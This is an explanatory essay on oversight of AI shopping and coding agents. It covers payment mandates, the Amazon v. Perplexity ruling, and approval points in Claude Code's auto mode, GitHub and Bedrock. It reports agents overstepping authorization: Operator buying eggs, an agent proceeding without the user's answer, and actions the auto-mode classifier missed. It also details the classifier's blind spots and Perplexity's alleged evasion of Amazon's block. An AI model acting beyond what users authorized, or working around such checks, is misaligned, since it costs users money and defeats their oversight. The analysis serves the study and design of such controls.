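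AP2 has a similar weakness even with one agent. Under its rules, the agent must not submit a second purchase under the same open mandate unless the first has been rejected, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to refuse the duplicate. Much of the protection therefore depends on software supplied with the agent. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a single-use rule to AP2 to deal with such repeats.

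Revoking permission also gets more complicated. The survey describes VERA, a system that treats permissions as links between parties and lets someone cancel a single link. If two departments use the same purchasing agent and one withdraws its permission, the agent keeps the access it holds through the other. This is sensible, but a manager who cancels one link could wrongly assume that the agent has stopped.

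Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover passing mandates between agents. An open mandate is tied to one agent's key, so the employer could let the supplier's agent assemble the basket but have its own agent sign for the purchase. The credential provider would then check the order against the employer's original limits.

### Who pays for the wrong printer?

When every check passes, the shop and the bank know that the agent was authorized to make a purchase within certain limits, but not whether the user wanted this particular one. A $195 printer can satisfy the mandate and still not work with her laptop. In *Who Said 'Buy'?*, Wagner and Mushahwar give the example of a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen.

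A legal commentary on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user delegated something, the agent and the card are genuine, and the shop acted in good faith, but she disputes the result. The commentary distinguishes these purchases from fraud, where an attacker has stolen her credentials, and from purchases she clearly authorized but regrets. According to the commentary, the parties will argue over which category a purchase belongs in.

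Existing payment rules are better suited to theft. US federal rules protect credit and debit card holders against charges they didn't authorize, and credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that a shop didn't deliver as agreed. Neither ground fits the $195 printer well, because she authorized the agent and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Her case is stronger for the $260 printer, but as PYMNTS points out, her bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what she authorized.

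The merchant may lose money too. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that the bank has often refunded the customer before the merchant can respond. Under a Visa rule, a US merchant can overturn a fraud claim by showing earlier undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the same device or internet address. If an agent shops from its host's servers, those details may not match the purchases the customer made from her own laptop, so the merchant could lose this defence even though it did nothing wrong.

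European law requires strong customer authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, for many online payments. The bank that issued the card becomes liable for fraud on an authenticated payment. But Mekkaoui notes that this arrangement gives the bank no leverage against a customer who authenticated the payment herself, and the dispute is then about what she intended.

Signed mandates would therefore help the user in some disputes and hurt her in others. If the agent spends $260 under a $200 mandate, the record supports her. If it buys a poor printer for $195, the record helps the shop and the bank show that she authorized the purchase. She would then depend on the shop's returns policy or a voluntary refund.

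American Express has promised to protect eligible customers "in the future" from charges caused by an agent's error, according to ABC Money, provided the agent is registered and sends the company the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible, and the company may refuse claims based on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice". It might therefore cover the user who set a $200 limit but refuse one who asked for a really nice printer.

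No settled rule yet requires the agent provider to pay. At the conference PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The interviewer in *Mastercard* (2026), PYMNTS's interview with an executive of the card network, observes that consumers expect protection whatever happens, while merchants want the "agent broker" to be liable.

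The attorney's position makes sense for the $260 printer, because the provider's software exceeded a clear price limit. It is harder to apply to a $195 printer she dislikes. Making the provider pay for every purchase that disappoints her would hold it responsible for her taste, and it would probably respond by asking her to confirm every order.

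## May a platform refuse an agent sent by its own customer?

A signed mandate can prove to a shop that the user authorized her agent, but it doesn't oblige the shop to serve the agent. In September 2026, people who sent Meta's new assistant, Muse, to shop on Amazon saw a popup warning that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

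Amazon can probably turn agents away like this, because a US appeals court has left it free to set terms for its own customers. Amazon has had less success using an anti-hacking law to stop Perplexity, which makes another shopping agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If the user asked it to find a printer on Amazon, it would work like this:

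1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what her browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
3. Her browser carries out the instructions, exchanging data with Amazon directly from her computer.

Perplexity is both the agent provider and the host here, and Amazon is the outside platform. But Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats this as decisive.

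Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet did neither. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents weren't welcome, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon spot and block the Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it.

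Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying".

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins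 Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order on March 17, the day it was due to take effect, so the ban never came into force (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4. On August 18, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

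### Who entered the site?

Judge Chesney had asked whose permission counted. The appeals court started with an earlier question, namely who had entered Amazon's computers at all. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization.
2. "Whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company.
3. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person, so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
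4. The user's browser sent the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's.
5. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and Perplexity did not.

If Perplexity didn't access the site, it doesn't matter under this statute whether Amazon authorized it to. The judges also found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

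The fourth step, about which computer sent the requests, cleared Perplexity, but the claim that the Assistant is a tool has attracted most of the attention. That claim rules out only the software as the responsible party. It leaves both the user and Perplexity as candidates, because a company can break into a computer with a tool as easily as a person can.

Both sides had argued over that step. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill function, which enters a customer's address for her. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing where the Assistant went. Amazon's argument is more persuasive on this point, since autofill doesn't choose which printer a customer buys. But the question under the CFAA was who gained access, and a company can direct an agent without gaining access itself.

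The California claim failed for the same reasons, but they seem less convincing here. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the state law is broader and quotes the court's description of it as covering the person "accessing or causing the access". Instructions from Perplexity's servers seem to have at least partly caused the access.

The court also had to address *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, its own 2016 decision. Power Ventures ran a service that logged in to Facebook with details users had shared voluntarily. The court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that Judge Chesney was the first to apply this ruling to AI agents.

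In both cases the users agreed, the platform objected and the company carried on, but the appeals court distinguished them on whether the company itself had accessed the platform's servers. Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and the 2016 judges had concentrated on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that the company itself had accessed Facebook's servers. In Perplexity's case, such access was the point in dispute. The court also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither company's servers communicated with the platform's.

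*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law, and the legal outcome depends heavily on how the agent is built. Suppose the woman who wants a printer uses an agent that works in a remote browser on its provider's servers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did. Her instruction and her purchase are the same, but the requests now come from the provider's computers. A court could find that the provider had accessed the site, and a letter from the shop forbidding further visits might then be enough to make them unlawful. It is hard to see why the browser's location should decide whether a customer may send an agent, though it is a reasonable way to decide whether someone has broken into a computer.

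### What Amazon can still do

The judges limited their ruling to "access" under the two statutes, on the record before them, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as interfering with someone's property). In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

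A platform can win a contract claim even when its CFAA claim fails. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. Later that year a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

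Amazon may find it harder to use this route against Perplexity. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's conditions on agents address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not outside companies. On that reading, the customer is in breach, not Perplexity.

The court protected her choice of browser by treating her as the person who entered the site, and the same reasoning makes her the obvious person for Amazon to pursue. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this problem in comments published with McCarthy's article. Amazon would gain little from suing people who want to buy printers, so a blocked session or a suspended account seems more likely than a lawsuit. Even so, she would be answering for Perplexity's decision that the Assistant would not identify itself. She couldn't control that decision,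 and she may not have known that Amazon's terms required the Assistant to identify itself.

Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what agent providers do for their users. The law will treat a provider as the one acting if it does enough for the user, but nobody knows yet how much that is. He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

The case has continued on narrower claims. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a November 20 hearing the judge thought at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On December 1 the judge dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon proceed with claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against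 Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Both developments fit the August ruling, which covered one design on one set of facts. The claim about employees concerns people using Amazon, and a phone app may not work the way a desktop browser does.

### Good and bad reasons to refuse

The court ruled only on what one statute covers and left open whether shops ought to accept their customers' agents. The dispute over Muse is more useful on that question because Amazon has given its reasons.

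Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Zhang and Xu, in their economic study of account use, distinguish the two because a delivery company seeks access to the restaurant's business for itself, while an agent acts for a customer who already has the right to do what the agent does. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since Meta and Perplexity are building businesses on these purchases. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the conflict as one over who will control the customer relationship.

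Amazon objects on security grounds that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. It has also complained that Comet sends sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, which is plausible because the Assistant works from screenshots. Meta replies that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* also reports Meta's claim that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online. These safeguards may be good, but Amazon has only Meta's description of them to rely on.

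Agents also make fraud detection harder. Shops look for unusual behaviour to catch thieves using stolen accounts, and a customer's agent can look unusual too. Amazon said it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's. The obvious remedy is for agents to identify themselves, which would take their providers very little engineering work. But identifying an agent also makes it easier to block, so a provider that expects its agent to be blocked has a reason to hide it. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would be more persuasive if providers could expect it to admit the ones that do.

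Agents can also put more load on a site, since software comparing printers might open hundreds of pages where a shopper would open ten. The site can deal with this by limiting requests, without banning anyone.

Other people's data is harder to deal with. The user's order history may include the addresses of friends she has sent presents to, and they never agreed to let Perplexity's servers process screenshots of it. She could copy out those addresses by hand, but she probably wouldn't, and certainly not every time she bought something. The problem would be far worse on a social network, where other people wrote most of what is in her inbox.

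A user who may search, compare and order by hand can reasonably ask why the shop should care if software does it for her. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon's position would let platforms use criminal law to block technology their users choose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)), and the court agreed that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Amazon's best reply is that the user accepted its conditions and can still order the printer herself. That is a fair answer for one printer, but a weaker one for somebody who finds the site difficult to use or wants an agent to compare prices across ten shops.

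She also has reason to suspect the shop's motives. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages gives this claim some support, because a customer who valued those pages could have visited them. But Amazon says that its own tool for shopping at other companies' sites, Buy for Me, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so it is at least asking competitors to follow a rule it claims to follow.

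Zhang and Xu observe that a single restriction can both protect customers and exclude competitors. A court would therefore struggle to sort bans by motive, so they ask instead who should have the power to refuse an agent.

### Delegation rights

They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can revoke the right, and the agent can't do anything in the account that she couldn't. The agent acts as her representative and doesn't become a new account holder. The right concerns only how she uses her account, so it gives her no claim on the shop's servers or data.

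The model has three parties (the user, the agent provider and the platform) and two stages. In the first stage, each party invests in making the arrangement work. The user sets out her preferences and learns to monitor the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform invests in measures such as authentication and fraud prevention. Much of this investment is useless elsewhere, and no contract can specify it fully in advance. In the second stage, the parties bargain over the value they have created. What each party can expect from the bargain affects how much it invests in the first stage.

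Under platform control, the shop can refuse any agent. Once the user and the provider have invested in an agent, the shop can threaten to shut it out unless the shop gets a larger share of the gains. The user and the provider know this, so they invest too little, a problem economists call hold-up. Under user control, the shop has to accept the user's agent. This protects the user's and the provider's investment but gives the provider less reason to be careful, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the shop or its other customers.

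Zhang and Xu divide the value using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the user, the provider and the platform together create a value of 90 (the numbers here are invented, not from the paper). If no smaller group can produce anything, all three are equally necessary and each gets 30. Now suppose the user and the provider can make 60 without the platform's cooperation, for example by having the agent click through the shop's ordinary pages. The platform then adds 30 if it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its average is 10, and the other two split the remaining 80.

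| Party | No smaller group can produce anything | User and provider can make 60 without the platform |
|---|---|---|
| User | 30 | 40 |
| Agent provider | 30 | 40 |
| Platform | 30 | 10 |

In general, if $W$ is the value all three create together and $S$ is the value the user and provider can create without the platform, the user and the provider each get $W/3 + S/6$, and the platform gets $(W - S)/3$.

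Suppose the provider could spend 4 on adapting its agent to the shop, and this would raise the joint value by 9. The group would benefit, but under platform control the provider's share rises by only 3, so it doesn't spend the money. Under user control, the improvement also raises $S$ by 9 and the provider's share rises by 4.5, so it goes ahead.

Now suppose the provider could spend 4 on a safeguard that prevents 9 of harm to the shop's other customers. If the provider doesn't have to pay for that harm, it gains nothing from the safeguard and leaves it out. A platform that can refuse the agent could require the safeguard.

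User control may also weaken the platform's incentives, at least in this example. If the shop improves its ordinary pages so that $W$ and $S$ both rise by 9, its share doesn't change. It would gain more by improving something that only cooperating agents can use.

### Certified delegation

Under Zhang and Xu's preferred arrangement, a shop can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets a verifiable standard of conduct. The shop can still refuse agents that don't meet the standard. In the example, a provider's payoff falls from 40 to 30 if its agent fails certification, so the provider would pay 4 for the safeguard to avoid losing 10.

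Under this scheme, the user must explicitly authorize the agent and be able to revoke that authorization. The provider must build an agent that keeps to rate limits, takes only the data it needs, meets security requirements and leaves auditable records. The platform must admit certified agents, but it keeps the authority to protect its systems and other people from uncertified ones. An access token with a narrow scope could show what the user authorized but not how the provider handles her data, so somebody would have to inspect the provider.

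The paper includes simulations in which certification wastes less value than either of the simpler regimes. Zhang and Xu describe these as illustrations of how the model behaves, not as estimates of any actual dispute. They don't claim that one regime is best everywhere, and would give users more control where the users' own effort and the agent's ability create most of the value, and platforms more control where privacy or harm to third parties matters most. This would favour the agent more when it is buying a printer than when it is using a social network.

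Some features of the Amazon disputes fit the model well. Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after its launch, when Meta had already paid to build it, and said that the two companies were in direct discussions. This roughly matches hold-up, although Amazon's security concerns may also be sincere.

Comet is a harder case. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that bypass security systems or override access controls, so if Comet bypassed Amazon's August 2025 barrier, as Amazon alleges, it would not have qualified for protection. But Amazon built that barrier to keep Comet out, and under certified delegation it could not have shut out a certified agent just for being automated. Since there was no certificate to apply for, Perplexity could either identify the Assistant and let Amazon block it, or leave it unidentified and risk a lawsuit.

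Certification would give providers a better option if an independent body set the standard. A shop that wrote its own could make it impossible to meet and so keep control over which agents get in. Agent providers would be tempted to make the standard too easy. A demanding standard would also be easier for Meta to meet than for a small developer, so users might end up with a protected right to choose only among the agents of a few large companies.

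## Who approves the agent's actions, and at what point?

A shop can admit the user's agent without settling who approves the order. A user buying a printer might approve a shortlist, one particular order or every order under $200, and she may still be able to return the printer afterwards. The chat application, her employer, the shop and her card company may also be able to stop the purchase.

Coding agents are a useful second example because their makers document the approval settings in detail. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in her company's website. The agent edits files, runs commands and proposes a change, which somebody then has to merge and deploy.

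### Five points of approval

The user can first give approval when the agent proposes a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads the code and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit the source until the developer approves. At that point she can see what the agent intends to do, but not whether it will work. When she approves the plan, she can also choose to leave later checks to software or to review each edit herself. For the printer, the plan might be a shortlist with prices.

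The second point for approval is just before an individual action. The application pauses before sending the order and shows the user the tool and its inputs. She can see what the order is but may know little about the steps that led to it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, therefore recommends also showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. The reasoning is probably the least useful of these, since an agent may make up its explanation.

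Someone other than the user may approve the action at this point. In the workplace version, the order goes to a manager under the employer's $150 rule, and that manager may be on leave. AWS recommends a time limit, a backup reviewer and, typically, blocking the operation if nobody answers. Blocking makes more sense here than Mechanical Turk's automatic approval, which protected workers' pay, because an agent has no pay to protect.

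Whoever builds the approval step also decides what the approver sees. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* says that the developer of the tool server, the application or the agent can add this step. Its sample code for an approval queue sets each request's amount to 0, with a comment that the real figure should come from elsewhere. The code also passes "admin" as the name of whoever clicks the button. If a developer copied it unchanged, the manager would see "$0" above a line asking for $260, and the record wouldn't show who had approved it.

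A standing permission covers a whole class of later actions. For example, a user might turn off approval prompts for orders under $200 from one shop. When she agrees, she sees a description of the class but none of the orders. AWS recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command, set of inputs or resource, making it easy to audit and revoke, and never approving all operations of one type. Granting too much can be very easy, though. Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and also changes who reviews later ones.

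Someone can also judge the finished result before it takes effect, as a pull request reviewer does, but the printer purchase has no such stage.

The last point at which the user can intervene is after the agent has acted, when she can try to correct the result. She has the printer and knows more about it than she did before, but she has to pack it up and hope the shop accepts returns. The developer can reverse a merged change, but she can't recall the emails that the faulty code sent to customers.

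### Compelled or advised, person or software

People describe many of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". For coding agents, *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) separates two questions that this phrase combines: whether the system stops until the check happens, and whether a person performs the check.

Sometimes no human approves the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, a page for developers building agents with its software kit, explains that the developer's code can immediately approve calls to some tools, so the run continues without waiting for a person to answer. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes confirmation from "a human or supervising system".

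| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled | Claude Code's prompts in Manual mode; GitHub's required approvals; Amazon Bedrock's user confirmation, where a developer has enabled it | Claude Code's auto mode; GitHub's required tests; Cursor's approval of low-risk pull requests; the check of a signed payment mandate |
| Advised | Guidance to review a change before merging it; GitHub Copilot's plan, which a developer can read but doesn't have to accept | Cursor's Bugbot, which comments on changes without blocking them; auto mode's warning about a suspicious report from a second agent |

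Cursor, a coding tool, scores the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a threshold that a person set earlier. If a repository requires one approval before a change is merged, that approval could come from Cursor.

Auto mode as a whole belongs with the software checks because the software lets some actions through without a person reviewing them. Farrag and Saber classify one of its checks as human, because a person has to release the block when the software stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. That classification works for the actions the software stops.

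"Compelled" describes what a check does once it is on. By Farrag and Saber's count, someone can turn off, leave off or bypass 13 of the 15 compelled checks in their main list, so who controls the setting matters a great deal.

A check by a person isn't always the stronger one. The $200 limit, for example, is safer with software than with a tired user.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic built auto mode partly because users were approving nearly all the prompts.

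Developers originally had to enable auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September 2026, it was the starting mode on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In current versions, it is the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, except for organisations under US health-privacy settings. Developers who had already chosen another mode generally keep that mode. Scripts start in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up something to approve it.

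With some exceptions, auto mode handles an action in this order:

1. It applies any rules the developer or an administrator has written to allow an action, deny it or always ask.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the developer.

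The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Hidden text in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't argue for a bad action. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

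AWS also advises against letting a model exposed to untrusted content classify risk, but it goes further and recommends that fixed rules make the final decision. Anthropic shields its classifier from much of that content but still leaves many decisions to a model. Fixed rules would be more predictable, but it is hard to write rules that identify every harmful command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports three tests:

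| Test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Missed 17% |

The last row is the most relevant to responsibility and the least certain. Its 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rates may differ.

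In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but allowed it on weak evidence of consent. For example, when a developer said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise skip every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully. It intended the mode mainly for the first group. Now that auto mode is the default, careful reviewers get it too unless they change the setting, and Anthropic is responsible for that choice.

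A developer can set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that violate them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and a limit may disappear with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for a guarantee. Approvals in conversation also have to be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because it doesn't name the branch.

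Auto mode's default rules block the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but they generally allow it to push changes straight to the main branch. A company that wants every change reviewed therefore has to set a rule on GitHub rather than rely on auto mode.

Claude Code can also skip nearly all permission checks. Before a developer first uses this mode interactively, she has to accept responsibility for what the agent does without those checks. Her employer's administrator can disable both this mode and auto mode, so the choice to use either one at work may not be hers alone.

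### GitHub's review rules

When Claude Code pushes a change to GitHub, GitHub is an outside platform, and its rules apply whatever Claude Code's own settings allow. An administrator can protect a branch by requiring any of the following before a merge:

- a set number of approvals
- approval from someone other than the last person to push a change
- a new approval if the code changes after a review
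- approval from the people who own that part of the code
- passing tests

According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's documentation doesn't plainly state the defaults for these rules, but its instructions imply that they are off until someone configures them. Administrators can also bypass branch protection by default. A small team that has never opened the settings page may therefore have no required review.

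GitHub places further limits on its own agent, Copilot, which can't approve or merge its own pull requests. If the repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who assigned the task doesn't count. This is sensible, because she would be approving work done on her behalf. By default, GitHub also doesn't run the automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access clicks a button, although an administrator can remove this step.

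These limits are incomplete. GitHub also offers an "agent merge" feature that lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the rules allow. A person still starts the process but may not be watching when the merge happens.

Automatic merging raises a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer approves a change on Monday while the tests are still running. The agent, which can write to the branch, pushes another edit that evening, and GitHub merges everything on Tuesday. The record shows a human approval, but the reviewer never saw the final code. An administrator can prevent this by turning on the rule that requires a new approval after each change.

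### Amazon Bedrock's two patterns

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, gives developers two ways to involve the user. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an agent that books time off for employees.

With user confirmation, the agent pauses before a particular action, and the application shows the employee the action and its details. She can confirm or reject it, and the agent carries it out if she confirms. With return of control, the agent prepares the request and hands it to the application, which can show her an editable form. She might notice that her leave starts on a Sunday and change the date. The application, rather than the agent, then submits the request.

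The second pattern, which lets the user change the request, gives her more control but leaves the application more to check. In AWS's example, an employee asks for three days off and the agent confirms that she has five available. If she then changes the request to 100 days, the agent's check is out of date and the application has to catch the error.

In the printer example, user confirmation would let the user refuse the $260 order. Return of control could let her pick another printer on the same screen, if the application checked the new total against her $200 limit. The application would then place the order itself, so its maker would find it harder to blame the agent for an overspend.

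According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the agent's developer decides which actions need the user's confirmation, so the user can't count on being asked.

AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, though existing customers can keep using it. Its successor, AgentCore, has an equivalent of return of control, in which the agent calls a function that runs in the customer's own code.

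### When the agent decides to ask

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence", and the user can interrupt it or take over the browser. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some tasks outright, such as bank transfers.

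The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that the agent needed the user's input to check out a basket, but could sometimes ask a question and go ahead without an answer. The product has probably changed since. Spur, a software company, reports on its blog that OpenAI replaced agent mode in July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, which asks before making bookings and payments.

When the model decides whether to ask for approval, it may miss an action that needs it. A check in the host's code runs whenever its condition is met, regardless of the model's judgment. AARP, the US organisation for older people, recalls an early failure in which Operator, a previous OpenAI agent, "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs during a newspaper columnist's test. A fixed rule requiring approval for every payment would have stopped that order even if the agent had found nothing wrong with it.

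How often an agent asks questions is also a design choice. According to AWS, a Bedrock agent fills in missing information with default values or guesses unless the developer configures it to ask. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when the developer's instructions rely on it doing so. Both choices reduce interruptions, but they also make the absence of questions poor evidence that the agent understood the task.

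An agent's own questions are still useful because they can cover things that no rule anticipates. A spending limit, for example, wouldn't prompt the agent to ask whether the user needs a scanner. AWS's sample code for AgentCore includes a request much like hers, to find a keyboard under $200 and "request approval". The agent must ask if it can buy the keyboard only through the function that asks for approval, but it could skip the question if it also has a separate purchasing tool.

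A tool's developer can sometimes ensure that the user is asked before the tool runs. Claude Code recognizes a label for tools that require the user's involvement, and no mode approves those tools automatically. A shop that put this label on its ordering tool could make Claude Code ask the user about every order, or refuse the order when nobody is there to answer.

The difference also affects who has to explain a bad purchase. If the agent should have asked and didn't, the agent provider, which trained or configured it, is mainly responsible for explaining why. If a check was available but off, whoever left it off has to explain. That may be the host's maker, the employer or the user.

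### The two tasks compared

The GitHub defaults in this table are Farrag and Saber's inferences.

| Action | Approver | Information shown | Default | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer: place an order through a Bedrock agent | User | The action and its details, such as the model and price | Off until the developer enables it | By cancelling early or returning the printer |
| Printer: check out with ChatGPT's agent | User | The agent's request and the shop's page | On, according to OpenAI | By cancelling early or returning the printer |
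| Printer: spend over $150 at work | Manager | Whatever the employer's approval software displays | Off until the employer sets it up | By cancelling early or returning the printer |
| Printer: pay under a signed $200 mandate while the user is away | Software at the company that holds her payment details | The total and the signed limit | Payment fails if the total is over the limit | By return or refund |
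| Code: start work on a plan in Claude Code | Developer | The written plan | Only in plan mode | Yes, no source code has changed yet |
| Code: edit an ordinary project file in Claude Code | Nobody in auto mode, the developer in Manual mode | The proposed edit, in Manual mode | Auto mode in interactive sessions | Yes, if she saved the earlier version |
| Code: run a risky command in Claude Code | Classifier in auto mode, the developer in Manual mode | In auto mode, her messages, the project's instructions and the agent's tool calls | Auto mode in interactive sessions | Sometimes, but deleted data may be gone |
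| Code: merge the change on GitHub | A second developer | The changed lines and test results | Off until an administrator requires it | The code can, but not what it did in the meantime |
| Code: deploy through GitHub | Reviewers named by an administrator | The deployment waiting for approval | Off until an administrator sets it up | Usually, but not its effects on customers |

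## Does a person's approval amount to oversight?

The user's approval of the printer order amounts to oversight only if she understood the order and could still have stopped it. The host's log records that she tapped "approve", but not whether she met either condition.

To understand a proposed action, a person needs relevant information, enough time to read it and the competence to judge it. To correct or stop the action, she needs the power to refuse it and the chance to do so before it takes effect. The table shows whether two approvals meet these conditions. In the second, a coding agent has rewritten 3,000 lines overnight, and a developer must review them before an afternoon release.

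| Condition | Printer for $260 | Code change of 3,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Met for the price, if the screen shows the total | Partly met: she can open every changed line, but the agent's reasons may be missing or invented |
| Time | Met, since reading one total takes seconds | Not met: at five seconds a line, reading takes over four hours |
| Competence | Met for the price, since the user knows her budget | Depends on how well she knows this part of the code |
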